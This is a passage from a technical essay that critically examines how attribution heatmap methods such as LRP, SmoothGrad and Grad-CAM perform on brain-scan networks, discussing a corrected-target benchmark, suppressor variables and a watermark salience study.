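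Böhle and colleagues also found that, among the patients their network classified correctly, those with a smaller hippocampus had higher LRP scores there, with a correlation of −0.56. For Guided Backpropagation, the correlation was close to zero. They take this as a sign that LRP assigns scores to voxels in a meaningful way.

Some of the correlation could also come from how LRP works. It divides the network's output for Alzheimer's disease across the whole brain, so a patient with a higher output has more relevance to distribute. People with a smaller hippocampus tend to have more shrinkage elsewhere too, and probably a higher output. Some correlation could therefore appear even if the network relied on the ventricles and LRP wrongly assigned part of their relevance to the hippocampus. Repeating the calculation with the hippocampus's share of the total relevance would remove this effect.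 Zhou and colleagues point out more generally that agreement with expert knowledge shows only that an explanation is plausible.

### Does agreement among methods resolve it?

Agreement between methods helps if their errors are independent. In the earlier case, 20% of networks use the ventricles and each method highlights the wrong structure 20% of the time. If one method highlights the ventricles, there is a 50% chance that the network used them. If two independent methods both highlight them, the chance rises to 80%. But if the second method always makes the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 50%.

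Attribution methods are often closely related. The basic form of LRP usually matches Input × Gradient, and Excitation Backprop, which Siegel and colleagues also tested, is equivalent to LRP with only positive contributions. Siegel and colleagues note that DeepLift becomes Input × Gradient when the reference scan is all zeros. Even methods with different formulas can share a weakness, such as a tendency to highlight sharp edges.

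A majority vote would also depend on which methods the researchers included. In the multiple sclerosis experiment, the six methods split three to three. Siegel and colleagues tested LRP with four sets of rules, so if all four highlighted the ventricles and were counted separately, the vote would be six to three. Adding several versions of SmoothGrad with different amounts of noise could produce the opposite majority, and neither result would provide new evidence about the network.

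### Fixing what the network can use

Once researchers know p, they can calculate e from the equation for the pass rate. If no network uses the proxy, p is zero and the explanation method is responsible for every failure. Researchers can therefore solve the problem by controlling which features the network can use.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) discusses a test that joins photographs of different classes into a grid, then checks whether the heatmap for one class falls on the matching photograph. In one grid with two kinds of dog, the network's output for one dog also responded to features of the other. A heatmap that highlighted both dogs lost points, but it may have accurately shown what the network used.

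Rao and colleagues instead processed each photograph in the grid separately, so that each output depended on only one photograph. Any score that a heatmap for that output gives to another photograph must be an error. They also put images of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight a familiar object whether or not the network used it. In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted a butterfly that could not have affected the prediction.

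Cutting connections is more reliable than blanking out pixels, because a network can still respond to the blank patch. But Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their disconnected network is artificial. Disconnecting a brain-scan network from everything except the hippocampus would also be artificial, and it would remove the competing structures that make real heatmaps hard to interpret. Siegel and colleagues instead left the scans and the network intact and changed the number the network had to predict, so that it could no longer predict that number from other regions.

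## Building a target that other regions cannot predict

Siegel and colleagues subtracted the part of each raw IDP that could be predicted from the rest of the brain, then trained the network on the remainder, the corrected target (cIDP). They argue that any heatmap score outside the region the IDP measures must then be an error of the explanation method. Other researchers have inserted artificial lesions into scans to test explanations against a known answer, but a network may then learn to detect the insertion instead of anything that occurs in real brains.

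### From a raw volume to a corrected one

The researchers corrected all ten targets listed earlier, including the brightness of two deep nuclei, the pallidum and the putamen.

When the target is the volume of the left hippocampus, the correction starts from 99 measurements that the same software makes of structures below the cortex. For cortical targets, it starts from 444 measurements, which are the area, thickness and volume of 74 regions in each hemisphere. The researchers remove every measurement related to the target from the set. For the left hippocampus, they remove the volume and brightness of the hippocampus on both sides. If the right hippocampus stayed in, the correction would subtract everything the two hippocampi have in common, including much of the signal the network is supposed to find.

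They rescale the remaining measurements to the same mean and spread and run a principal component analysis. After the first weighted sum, P₁, the analysis finds further components, each of which captures as much as possible of the variation that is left and is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Head size and ageing probably dominate the first few. A linear regression then predicts the raw volume H from the first k components:

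H = b₀ + b₁P₁ + b₂P₂ + … + bₖPₖ + residual

The residual is the corrected target. Regression guarantees that it has no correlation with any of the k components in the people used for the fit. It may still be related to them nonlinearly, or to something the set doesn't measure. The analysis also ranks components by how much of the variation among the other regions they explain, not by how well they predict the hippocampus, so a low-ranked component left in the target could still be a good proxy.

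The last step is to choose k. The researchers started at zero and added five components at a time, or one at a time for the brightness targets. For each k, they repeated the voxel-by-voxel correlation test on the corrected target and mapped the results. They chose by eye the k whose map was best confined to the target region. For the right pallidum, the correlations covered much of the brain at k = 0, began to concentrate at k = 3 and fitted the nucleus closely at k = 15.

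Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is subjective. Removing too few components leaves proxies in place, while removing too many can remove some real signal. For example, if the software slightly misplaces the border between the caudate and the ventricle, one volume grows as the other shrinks, so subtracting everything the ventricle's volume predicts would also subtract some information about the caudate's edge. Removing variation by chance is a much smaller problem, since even 425 components of random noise would account for only about 1% of the variance in 45,720 people.

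The reported component counts are inconsistent. A principal component analysis can't produce more components than there are measurements, so a subcortical target can have at most 99, but the results list 120 to 175 for the pallidum, putamen, hippocampus and caudate. Elsewhere, the companion manuscript gives ranges of 20 to 75 for brightness and 15 to 55 for volumes, and the map that shows the right pallidum neatly isolated used 15 components, compared with 175 in the results. The researchers may have combined the cortical and subcortical measurements for some targets, but they don't mention doing so. Combining them would matter because it would also remove what the hippocampus shares with the cortex. The version that Siegel and colleagues posted in August 2025 has a placeholder instead of a link to the code, so readers can't check which counts they used.

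### What the corrected number means

In the one-factor model, hippocampal volume is H = 0.7G + h, where G is the general preservation of brain tissue and h is the local part. If the components capture G perfectly, the corrected target is

T = H − 0.7G = h

T has a variance of 0.51, about half that of the raw volume. Three imaginary people show how the two numbers differ:

| Person | G | Raw volume H | Corrected target T |
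|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken brain, hippocampus shrunken to match | −2 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Average brain, small hippocampus | 0 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Well-preserved brain, average hippocampus | 2 | 0 | −1.4 |

The first two people have hippocampi of the same size but different corrected values. The third person's hippocampus is average in size but counts as small, because the rest of the brain predicts a larger one.

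Siegel and colleagues describe the corrected volume as a more abstract measure of the local shape of the hippocampus. They expect it to relate more directly to conditions such as Alzheimer's disease because the correction removes the effects of age and sex. That could be true of early disease, if the hippocampus shrinks before the rest of the brain. But Alzheimer's also shrinks other regions and widens the ventricles, and the correction would subtract any hippocampal loss that correlates with those changes. The researchers advise caution about the measure's clinical meaning.

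A target with no clinical meaning can still be useful for testing heatmaps, provided it resembles clinical tasks closely enough that a method that works on the target will also work on those tasks. Nobody has tested whether these targets meet that condition.

### Prediction with the region blanked out

To check that the corrected targets were local, the researchers set every voxel of the target region to zero, trained new networks on the altered scans and tested them on scans altered in the same way.

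| Target | Components removed | R², raw target | R², corrected target | R², corrected target, region blanked out | Significant voxels inside the mask after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of pallidum, right | 175 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Intensity of putamen, left | 120 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Volume of hippocampus, left | 145 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Volume of caudate, left | 125 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 99% |
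| Volume of lateral ventricle, left | 55 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Volume of brain stem | 15 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 45% |
| Thickness of postcentral gyrus, right | 100 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 60% |
| Thickness of short insular gyrus, left | 325 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 52% |
| Area of gyrus rectus, left | 425 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 97% |
| Area of orbital gyrus, left | 145 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 96% |

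The two scores for the hippocampus are shares of different totals, so the drop from 0.83 to 0.72 doesn't mean that the second network measured it less accurately. If the corrected target had 51% of the raw variance, as in the one-factor model, an R² of 0.72 would leave a squared error of 0.28 × 0.51 ≈ 0.14 in the original units, compared with 0.17 for the network that predicted the raw volume.

For nine of the ten targets, blanking out the region removed nearly all of the accuracy. This is good evidence that the correction works as intended. It is better evidence than the last column, because the researchers chose the number of components to place the significant voxels in the target region, so finding them there is not an independent check. The retrained networks could also combine many weak signals and use nonlinear relationships, which a voxel-by-voxel map would miss.

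The hippocampus's 0.04 is small but probably not due to chance. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and true values, and with about 4,600 test scans, the uncertainty in that correlation is only about 0.015.

The brain stem is a clear exception, because the network still reached 0.31, or 40% of its full score, without it. The main paper nevertheless describes the accuracy as collapsing to about zero. The supplement mentions leftover predictability for the brain stem and the ventricles and attributes it to their extensive connections and large, well-defined shape, although the table gives 0.00 for the ventricle. A simpler explanation for the brain stem is that the researchers removed only 15 components, the fewest for any target, and more than half of the significant voxels still lay outside the mask. They kept the brain stem in the benchmark as one of two high-contrast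 targets. Heatmap scores outside the brain stem can't count as errors when the rest of the scan contains this much information about it.

### How much the mask removed

The companion manuscript does not make clear how much tissue the researchers blanked out. It gives two conflicting margins, 20 mm and 2 mm, as it does for the voxel counts.

The results fit the wider margin better, because a 2 mm margin would probably have left parts of many hippocampi visible and allowed some prediction. The supplement also cites this validation as evidence that tissue more than 2 cm from the target contains practically no information about it.

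But a 20 mm margin around the caudate or the hippocampus would also remove the adjoining parts of the ventricle, so the masking test couldn't rule out the ventricle as a proxy. The correction should have removed most of the linear relationship with ventricle volume, but masking was supposed to confirm this independently.

With the wider margin, the masking test would also not show that tissue between 2 and 20 mm from the target is uninformative. RMA would still count any score there as an error, because its ground-truth region extends only 2 mm beyond the target. The researchers' false-positive rate avoids this problem by counting only scores more than 20 mm away.

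With a 2 mm margin, the network might have seen the edges of unusually large brain stems, but with a 20 mm margin, its R² of 0.31 for the brain stem would have to come mostly from other structures.

The researchers took both hippocampi out of the correction set, so the correction doesn't remove what the two share only with each other, and the right hippocampus could still be a proxy for the corrected volume of the left one. Siegel and colleagues don't specify whether the mask covered both sides. If it covered only the left, the score of 0.04 means that the right hippocampus predicts almost nothing, which would be surprising given how alike the two are. If it covered both, the score doesn't show whether the right hippocampus is a proxy. This affects one of their main conclusions, that the false patterns in LRP maps are often bilateral, because some of the LRP scores on the opposite side could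 be faithful.

A score of zero also depends on the network. For the short insular gyrus, 48% of the significant voxels lay outside the mask after correction, so some information about the target remained there, but the retrained network still scored 0.00. That information may have been too weak to use. However, the companion manuscript describes networks with 18 layers, while the heatmaps in the main paper came from networks with 50. A larger network might have extracted slightly more, but with about 37,000 training scans, the difference is unlikely to be large.

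### A region can be useless alone and still be used

Suppose that these problems were solved, and that a network without the hippocampus scored exactly zero. It would still not follow that a network with the complete scan ignores everything outside the hippocampus. In the one-factor model, the best possible scores for the corrected target T = H − 0.7G are:

| What the network can measure | Best R² |
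|---|---|
| G, from the rest of the brain | 0 |
| H, from the hippocampus | 0.51 |
| Both | 1 |

G alone cannot predict T because the correction made T independent of it. The hippocampus alone gives only 0.51 because a large hippocampus could reflect either a high h, which raises T, or a well-preserved brain, which doesn't. A network that also measures G can tell the two apart and subtract the effect of preservation.

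Blanking out the hippocampus tests only the first row of the table. It shows that the other regions are insufficient, but not that they are unused.

The ventricles are an obvious place to measure G. In the model, their volume is V = −0.8G + v, where v is their own local variation. If the network measures only H and V, the best linear prediction of T is

T̂ = 0.74H + 0.42V

with an R² of 0.74. The weight on the ventricles is positive. Wide ventricles suggest a low G, so a hippocampus of a given size is larger than one would expect in that brain. For the raw volume, the weight was negative, because there wide ventricles were a sign of a small hippocampus. Comparing the signs could therefore help show whether a network uses the ventricles as a proxy or to correct for G, but Siegel and colleagues took absolute values before scoring their maps.

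Different tests of this imaginary network would give very different impressions of how much the ventricles matter:

| Test | R² |
|---|---|
| Network with hippocampus and ventricles | 0.74 |
| Set ventricle volume to the average, without retraining | 0.40 |
| Swap ventricle volumes between people at random, without retraining | 0.06 |
| Remove the ventricles and retrain | 0.51 |
| Remove the hippocampus and retrain | 0 |

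Siegel and colleagues ran only the test in the last row. A network could pass it perfectly and still lose nearly all its accuracy when someone swaps the ventricles.

The same conclusion follows from how they define the corrected target. Each component is a weighted sum of measurements of other regions, so one can rewrite the target as

T = H − (w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + …) − constant

where the X's are those other measurements and the w's are fixed weights. Unless its weight happens to be zero, the volume of the ventricles is part of the formula. If a person's ventricles widened while everything else stayed the same, the correct answer would change, and a network that looked only at the hippocampus would miss the change. Siegel and colleagues' statement that accuracy depends solely on the target region can't be literally true of a network that predicts such a target well.

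Real networks may need less outside information than the model suggests. Registration does part of the subtraction before the network receives the scan, because it removes most of the differences in head size. The effects of ageing remain, so the network still has to detect them, perhaps in the ventricles or the grooves of the cortex.

Researchers could measure how much the outside regions contribute by reversing the mask, keeping the hippocampus and a fixed margin and blanking out everything else. If a retrained network still had an R² of 0.72, the rest of the brain would add nothing and the localisation claim would be much stronger. If R² fell to 0.5, outside information would account for the difference. Siegel and colleagues report no such test.

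### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable is an input that contains no information about the target by itself but helps a model remove unwanted variation from another input. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example with two recording channels in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, which gives them weights of 1 and −1. Someone who read the weights as a map of the brain signal would wrongly conclude that it was equally strong in both channels.

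A suppressor can even get a larger weight than the informative channel. In another of their examples, one channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the condition to be detected, and the other had 0.04. The best linear classifier gave the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raised the correlation to 0.92.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes suppressors from confounders. A suppressor influences another input but not the target, while a confounder influences both. For raw hippocampal volume, G is a confounder, and the ventricles are a proxy because they reflect G. Subtracting G from the target removes G's link to the target, but G still affects how the hippocampus looks in the scan. The correction turns the ventricles from a proxy into a possible suppressor.

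Common ways of checking heatmaps can't tell the difference. Wilming and colleagues worked out the results for a model with two inputs, one informative and one a suppressor. Deleting the suppressor raises the squared error by

α²c²s₁²

where α is the weight on the informative input, s₁ is the standard deviation of the noise in that input, and c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs. Shuffling the suppressor between examples raises the error by twice as much. Both tests therefore treat the suppressor as important whenever the noise is correlated, and so do plain gradients, which in a linear model are simply the weights.

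Whether that is a mistake depends on what the map is for. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish inputs that influence a model's decision from inputs that are statistically related to the target. They imagine a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A good model would use the patient's sex to interpret the marker, but a doctor who saw "sex" among the important inputs might wrongly conclude that the disease depends on it. To prevent such misunderstandings, Wilming and colleagues propose counting an input as important only if it is statistically related to the target.

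In a later paper from the same research group, *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) discuss a case with the same form as the corrected hippocampal volume. An input X₁ equals the target minus a second input X₂, and the model adds X₁ and X₂ to recover the target. Its output is then statistically independent of X₂, even though the model needs X₂ to compute it. They argue that such cases make it unclear what "using a feature" means.

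The ventricles show why the phrase is ambiguous. As a person ages, the hippocampus shrinks and the ventricles widen, and a good network's prediction of T stays the same because the two changes cancel out. In that sense the network ignores the ventricles. But editing the scan to widen only the ventricles would raise the prediction. Which result matters depends on whether the reader wants to know if ageing affects the prediction or how the network computes it.

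Haufe and colleagues recommend methods that measure how each input varies with the model's output. In the one-factor example, the covariance between V and the prediction is 0.74 × (−0.56) + 0.42 ≈ 0, so such a method would correctly leave out the suppressor. With raw targets, however, it can highlight regions the network did not use. If a network measured raw hippocampal volume perfectly without using the ventricles, its output would still have a correlation of −0.56 with them, and the map would highlight them. Because the method shows which regions are associated with the prediction, it can't show whether a network used a proxy.

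### Which standard the benchmark applies

Siegel and colleagues knew about this problem. One of them, Stefan Haufe, co-wrote all of these papers on suppressors. In their supplement, they acknowledge that a network has to compare the target region with the global effects that the correction removed, which could explain some scores outside the region. They present this comparison as an advantage, because doctors also compare a brain region with what is normal for the patient's age. But they call suppressors "a rather technical insight of model behavior" and argue that in medicine, explanations should prioritize regions directly related to the target.

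This is a reasonable preference for someone who wants to know where a disease is. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) uses a similar rule for its benchmark of artificial images, in which a network has to recognise simple shapes on a noisy background, but it also controls whether suppressors are present. When the background noise is smooth, a network can use the pixels next to a shape to estimate the noise behind it and subtract it. This doesn't work when each pixel's noise is independent. Comparing the two conditions shows how much suppressors affect a method's score. The brain-scan benchmark has no equivalent comparison.

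The reply also replaces the benchmark's original question, which was whether a misplaced score comes from the method or from the network. If the network uses the ventricles as a suppressor, a faithful map should show them, and the benchmark will penalize it. A low benchmark score still means that the method is a poor guide to the target's location, but it doesn't prove that the method misrepresents the network. The correction largely rules out proxies as the reason a faithful map would show scores outside the region, but suppressors could still be the reason.

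The networks could have relied heavily on the ventricles even though the SmoothGrad maps stayed mostly on the target. In Rushmore and colleagues' young adults, the ventricle's volume varied by about ten times as many voxels as the hippocampus's. With the example's weights of 0.42 for the ventricle and 0.74 for the hippocampus, changing one voxel from fluid to tissue at the ventricle's edge would move the prediction about 18 times less than changing one at the hippocampus's edge. A faithful gradient map would therefore show the ventricles only faintly, even though the network would lose almost all its accuracy if someone swapped them between people. Siegel and colleagues also discarded all but the highest 1% of scores in each map, which could have removed the ventricles altogether.

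## How attribution methods behave when the answer is known

With the corrected targets, Siegel and colleagues could compare attribution methods on networks for which proxies offered little benefit. SmoothGrad nearly always scored the target region highest. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM often scored other regions highest, yet they are the two methods researchers use most on brain scans. In one review that the study cites, Grad-CAM and its close variants account for 23 of 42 uses and LRP for five.

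In February 2026, Clark and colleagues published a less reassuring result about related methods. On photographs, heatmaps highlighted a conspicuous watermark almost as strongly when it carried no information as when the network depended on it.

### Tasks and scores

For each task, Siegel and colleagues trained a 3D ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, using scans of about 45,000 people. Besides the ten corrected targets, they tested two "artificial diseases" and the volume of real lesions.

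A person has the first artificial disease if the corrected area of the gyrus rectus is above the 60th percentile and the corrected volume of the caudate is at or below the 40th. The second disease combines a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. The researchers left out everyone between the 40th and 60th percentiles on either measure. About 25% of the remaining people met both conditions, as expected if the two measures were independent. A network that used only one of the two regions could be right at most 75% of the time, because half of the people who meet one condition don't meet the other. The networks reached 83% and 80%, so they must have used both regions, and a good heatmap should highlight both.

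The lesions are white matter hyperintensities, bright patches that become more common with age and vascular disease. The network predicted their volume with an R² of 0.93, and the ground truth was an outline of each person's lesions. This is the most realistic task, but its ground truth is less certain. The target was the uncorrected volume of lesions near the ventricles, and the researchers report no test with the lesions blanked out, so the network could have used ventricle size as a proxy.

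They scored the maps by relevance mass accuracy (RMA) and two error rates. For the true positive rate, they gave each brain region the 99th percentile of the scores inside it, ranked the regions, and counted a scan as a hit if the target was among the top three. They refer to a ranking of 101 regions that keeps only the higher score of each left-right pair, so three random picks would hit about 3% of the time. With this ranking, a map that highlighted the hippocampus on the wrong side would still count as a hit.

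The threshold for a false positive is the 99th percentile of the scores inside the target region after it is widened by 2 cm. A scan counts as a false positive if its map exceeds that threshold outside the widened region, apparently even at a single voxel.

### False positives from LRP and SmoothGrad

The table gives the false positive rates for eight corrected targets. LRP-αβ uses α = 2 and β = 1. The "flat" version changes only the rule for the first layer, where it spreads relevance evenly over the voxels that feed each unit, whatever their intensity. The last column repeats the measure of how well the correction confined each target's correlations to its own region.

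| Target | LRP-αβ | LRP-αβ, flat first layer | SmoothGrad | Significant voxels inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of short insular gyrus | 98% | 86% | 4% | 52% |
| Thickness of postcentral gyrus | 83% | 63% | 22% | 60% |
| Volume of hippocampus | 68% | 41% | 0% | 90% |
| Volume of caudate | 53% | 29% | 0% | 99% |
| Intensity of putamen | 48% | 26% | 1% | 97% |
| Area of orbital gyrus | 32% | 26% | 5% | 96% |
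| Intensity of pallidum | 28% | 11% | 1% | 100% |
| Area of gyrus rectus | 22% | 8% | 2% | 97% |

The averages are 54% for LRP-αβ and 4% for SmoothGrad. A version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions did about as badly as LRP-αβ, averaging 56%.

SmoothGrad's rate of 0% shows that its map had no strong scores more than 2 cm from the hippocampus. The map may still have had strong scores in the ventricles, because parts of them fall within that 2 cm margin. RMA does penalise scores in those parts. The margin makes the LRP result more convincing, because blurring or uncertainty about the edge of the hippocampus can't explain strong scores more than 2 cm away.

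Some of the false positives may be faithful to what the networks used. LRP had its highest false-positive rates for the two thickness targets, where the correction had left at least 40% of the significant voxels outside the mask. Across the eight targets, the LRP-αβ rate correlates at −0.88 with the share of significant voxels inside the mask. Poor predictions explain this pattern less well, because the network for the gyrus rectus had the lowest false-positive rate despite an R² of only 0.41. Eight targets are too few to be sure, and retraining the networks without the target region revealed almost no other usable signal. But leftover proxies could account for part of the 98%, and perhaps for SmoothGrad's unusually high 22%.

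Suppressors may also explain some of LRP's distant scores, since a faithful map might show them. They don't seem to be the whole explanation, because the flat variant lowered the hippocampus rate from 68% to 41% on the same network, with the same suppressors. Siegel and colleagues also report strong results for Input × Gradient, the most basic form of LRP. The choice of rule therefore probably causes many of the distant scores. The benchmark supports the advice to prefer SmoothGrad for locating a target region, but it doesn't show that every score outside the region is an error.

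### Why LRP highlights the edges of the ventricles

Siegel and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- The αβ and positive-only rules may favour edges with strong contrast, such as the border between fluid and tissue.
- These rules give too little weight to negative contributions, or none. That may help to find an object in a photograph but distort the explanation of a predicted volume.
- Voxels with extreme intensities may receive too much relevance.

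A small network shows how ignoring negative contributions could draw relevance to the ventricles. Let a be a signal from the hippocampus and v a signal from the ventricles, both positive, and suppose that

p = a + v

q = v

output = p − q

The output always equals a, so the ventricles don't affect it. If a = 1 and v = 4, the output is 1. The basic LRP rule passes a relevance of 5 back to p and −4 to q. The ventricles get 4 of the 5 from p, which cancels the −4 they get through q. The hippocampus correctly ends up with 1 and the ventricles with 0.

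The positive-only rule drops the negative contribution from q and gives all the relevance to p. It then divides p's relevance in proportion to a and v, so the hippocampus gets 0.2 and the ventricles get 0.8. A stronger ventricle signal gets a larger share, even though it has no effect on the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution formulas, confirms that some LRP rules can give relevance to inputs that don't affect a model's output.

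The explanation based on extreme intensities doesn't fit the fluid itself. Before training, the researchers subtracted 232.55 from each voxel's intensity and divided by 414.41. Since the original intensities aren't negative, the darkest possible voxel has a value of −0.56, while one with an intensity of 1,000 has a value of 1.85. Dark fluid therefore can't have extreme values, but bright white matter can, and this could be relevant to the brain stem and the tissue around the ventricles.

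The flat rule ignores intensity in the first layer, so it offers a rough test of this explanation. It reduced false positives for all eight targets, lowering the average from 54% to 36% for LRP-αβ and from 56% to 42% for the positive-only version. Intensity in the first layer may therefore contribute, but most of the false positives remain when it is ignored.

The same rescaling weakens Siegel and colleagues' objection that Input × Gradient compares each voxel with non-brain tissue. After rescaling, an input of zero corresponds to an original intensity of 232.55, the average in the training data. This baseline is still arbitrary, but it doesn't represent missing tissue.

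Results from another field also suggest that the choice of rule matters. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) tested LRP on artificial biological networks with known answers. When the signal had a clear structure, LRP-ε and LRP-γ put about 93% to 98% of the relevance on the right nodes, more than LRP-αβ and the positive-only rule did. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator of the basic rule to keep it stable. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions but keeps the negative ones. When the signal was sparse, every rule put only 17% to 23% of the relevance on the right nodes.

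The brain-scan benchmark tested four versions of LRP. None of them used LRP-γ, and they used LRP-ε only in the last layer. Siegel and colleagues accept that LRP might work with rules adapted to brain scans, and have moved their analysis of LRP's settings to a separate manuscript.

### Grad-CAM finds some regions and misses others

Grad-CAM's true positive rate varied widely between targets. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, but the researchers also tried earlier layers, which have finer grids.

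| Target | Last layer | Third of four layer groups | Second layer group | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of caudate | 84% | 8% | 27% | 100% |
| Intensity of pallidum | 71% | 90% | 20% | 99% |
| Area of orbital gyrus | 68% | 4% | 9% | 99% |
| Area of gyrus rectus | 61% | 18% | 13% | 99% |
| Thickness of postcentral gyrus | 14% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Volume of hippocampus | 6% | 65% | 6% | 99% |
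| Intensity of putamen | 0% | 0% | 28% | 99% |
| Thickness of short insular gyrus | 0% | 0% | 4% | 99% |

A standard ResNet-50 shrinks its input about 32-fold in each direction by the last layer. If the 3D version does the same, each cell of the Grad-CAM map is about 3.2 cm wide and covers 33 cm³, nine times the volume of a young adult's hippocampus. The grid falls in the same place on every registered scan, so Grad-CAM might highlight a structure near the centre of a cell in most people and one near a corner in almost nobody. This could explain why it found the caudate in 84% of scans but never found the putamen. Shifting all the scans by half a cell would test this.

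Siegel and colleagues conclude that low resolution isn't the reason for the failures, because earlier, higher-resolution layers gave worse results on average. But changing the layer also changes how well Grad-CAM's formula fits the network. After the last convolutional layer, a ResNet averages each filter's map over all positions, so the gradient is the same everywhere and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. In earlier layers the gradient varies by position, so positive and negative values can cancel when Grad-CAM averages them. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this cancellation from the effect of resolution.

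Grad-CAM may also fail because it sets negative values to zero. The researchers scaled each target to an average of zero, so about half of the people have a negative value. If zeroing causes failures, Grad-CAM should miss the hippocampus more often in people with a small one, but the study doesn't report that comparison. Zeroing can't be the only cause, since Grad-CAM missed the putamen in everyone.

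The researchers emphasise the kind of feature that matters in a brain scan. Grad-CAM is based on the assumption that a network's last layers represent whole objects, built up from edges and simple shapes in earlier layers. A white matter lesion can be just a group of unusually bright voxels, which a network may not have to represent as a whole object.

### The reversed ranking on photographs

A second type of network, a 3D DenseNet-121, gave the same pattern on brain scans, with SmoothGrad ahead of LRP and Grad-CAM. Siegel and colleagues also applied the methods to a 2D ResNet-50 and 7,769 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using an outline of the labelled object as the ground truth. This time LRP and Grad-CAM had high RMA, and SmoothGrad did less well. The researchers infer that developers had tuned LRP and Grad-CAM to photographs, where objects have sharp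 edges, and that the tuning doesn't carry over to brain scans.

That is plausible, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways. The ImageNet network chose between classes, while most of the brain-scan networks predicted a continuous number. The researchers kept only positive scores for photographs but took absolute values for brain scans. They excluded objects that filled more than half of the photograph, but the remaining objects could still take up a much larger share of the image than a hippocampus does of a brain, which would suit a coarse method like Grad-CAM.

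The artificial-disease tasks involved classifying brain scans, and LRP and Grad-CAM still did badly on them, so the switch from predicting numbers to predicting classes is unlikely to be the main reason for the reversal.

The photographs also have no equivalent to the test of blanking out the hippocampus, so SmoothGrad's lower score on ImageNet may be partly due to the network using the objects' surroundings.

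The colour charts that compare the methods can make the reversal look larger than it is. For each task, they show

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

so the best method always gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Scores of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 would become 0, 0.5 and 1. The charts show the order of the methods but not how far apart they are.

### A watermark that only some networks relied on

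Clark and colleagues tested whether a heatmap responds to what a network has learned or just to what stands out in the image. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a translucent white watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict which animal was shown. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. For each version, they trained networks on five data splits with five sets of starting weights.

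They measured the relative importance of the watermark (RIW):

RIW = average score per pixel in the watermark / average score per pixel in the image

An RIW of 1 means the watermark's pixels scored no higher than average. The watermark covered about 12% of the image, so at an RIW of 2 it held about 24% of the total score.

The table shows how well each kind of network separated cats from dogs on the three test sets, measured by AUROC as a percentage. The last two columns give the average RIW when every test image had a watermark.

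| Watermark in training | AUROC, mostly on dogs | AUROC, on half of each | AUROC, no watermarks | RIW, LRP-ε | RIW, LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The fall from 92.3 to 79.0 shows that networks in the first row used the watermark as a shortcut. Networks in the second row did about equally well on all three test sets, yet their heatmaps gave the watermark nearly as much importance. The output of an edge-detection filter, which uses no network, also had an RIW of 1.7.

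Across the five attribution methods that Clark and colleagues tested, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, while whether the watermark had been informative or neutral in training explained only 2% to 3%. They conclude that salience, meaning how strongly a feature stands out, is the main influence on these heatmaps.

These results challenge a well-known success of LRP. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to conclude that a network was recognising horses by a photographer's watermark. The network may well have done so, but the new results suggest that LRP could have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not used it.

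The 2% to 3% figure understates the effect of training because it includes test images without a watermark, where the RIW was close to 1 for every network. Among images with a watermark, the published averages and standard errors imply that whether the watermark was informative or neutral explained roughly 9% to 19% of the variation. That is still far too little to diagnose a shortcut from a single heatmap.

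The high scores in the last row also have a partial explanation. These networks were trained without watermarks, and their AUROC fell from 89.8 to 84.7 when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs. The watermark therefore affected their output, so a faithful map should show it to some extent. Networks trained with it on half of each class may have learned to subtract it from the animal underneath, which would make it a suppressor. But neither effect explains why RIW was lower for networks that relied on the watermark as a shortcut than for networks trained without it.

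### The effect of brightness

Clark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with inverted colour codes, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The networks received the same information and did about equally well. With LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients relative to a reference image, the watermark now reduced the importance of the area it covered. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for networks trained with watermarks. LRP-αβ and Deconvolution, which sends only positive signals back through the network, continued to highlight the watermark.

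The formulas explain much of this. Suppose a linear model gives a weight of 2 to a bright pixel with value 0.9. Input × Gradient scores the pixel 1.8. After inversion, the pixel's value is 0.1 and the equivalent weight is −2, so the score is −0.2. The two models make identical predictions if their constant terms are adjusted, but the first score is nine times the size of the second. The size of the plain gradient is 2 for both. LRP-ε and the two other methods that reversed also multiply by pixel values, or by differences from a reference image that was black in the original coding.

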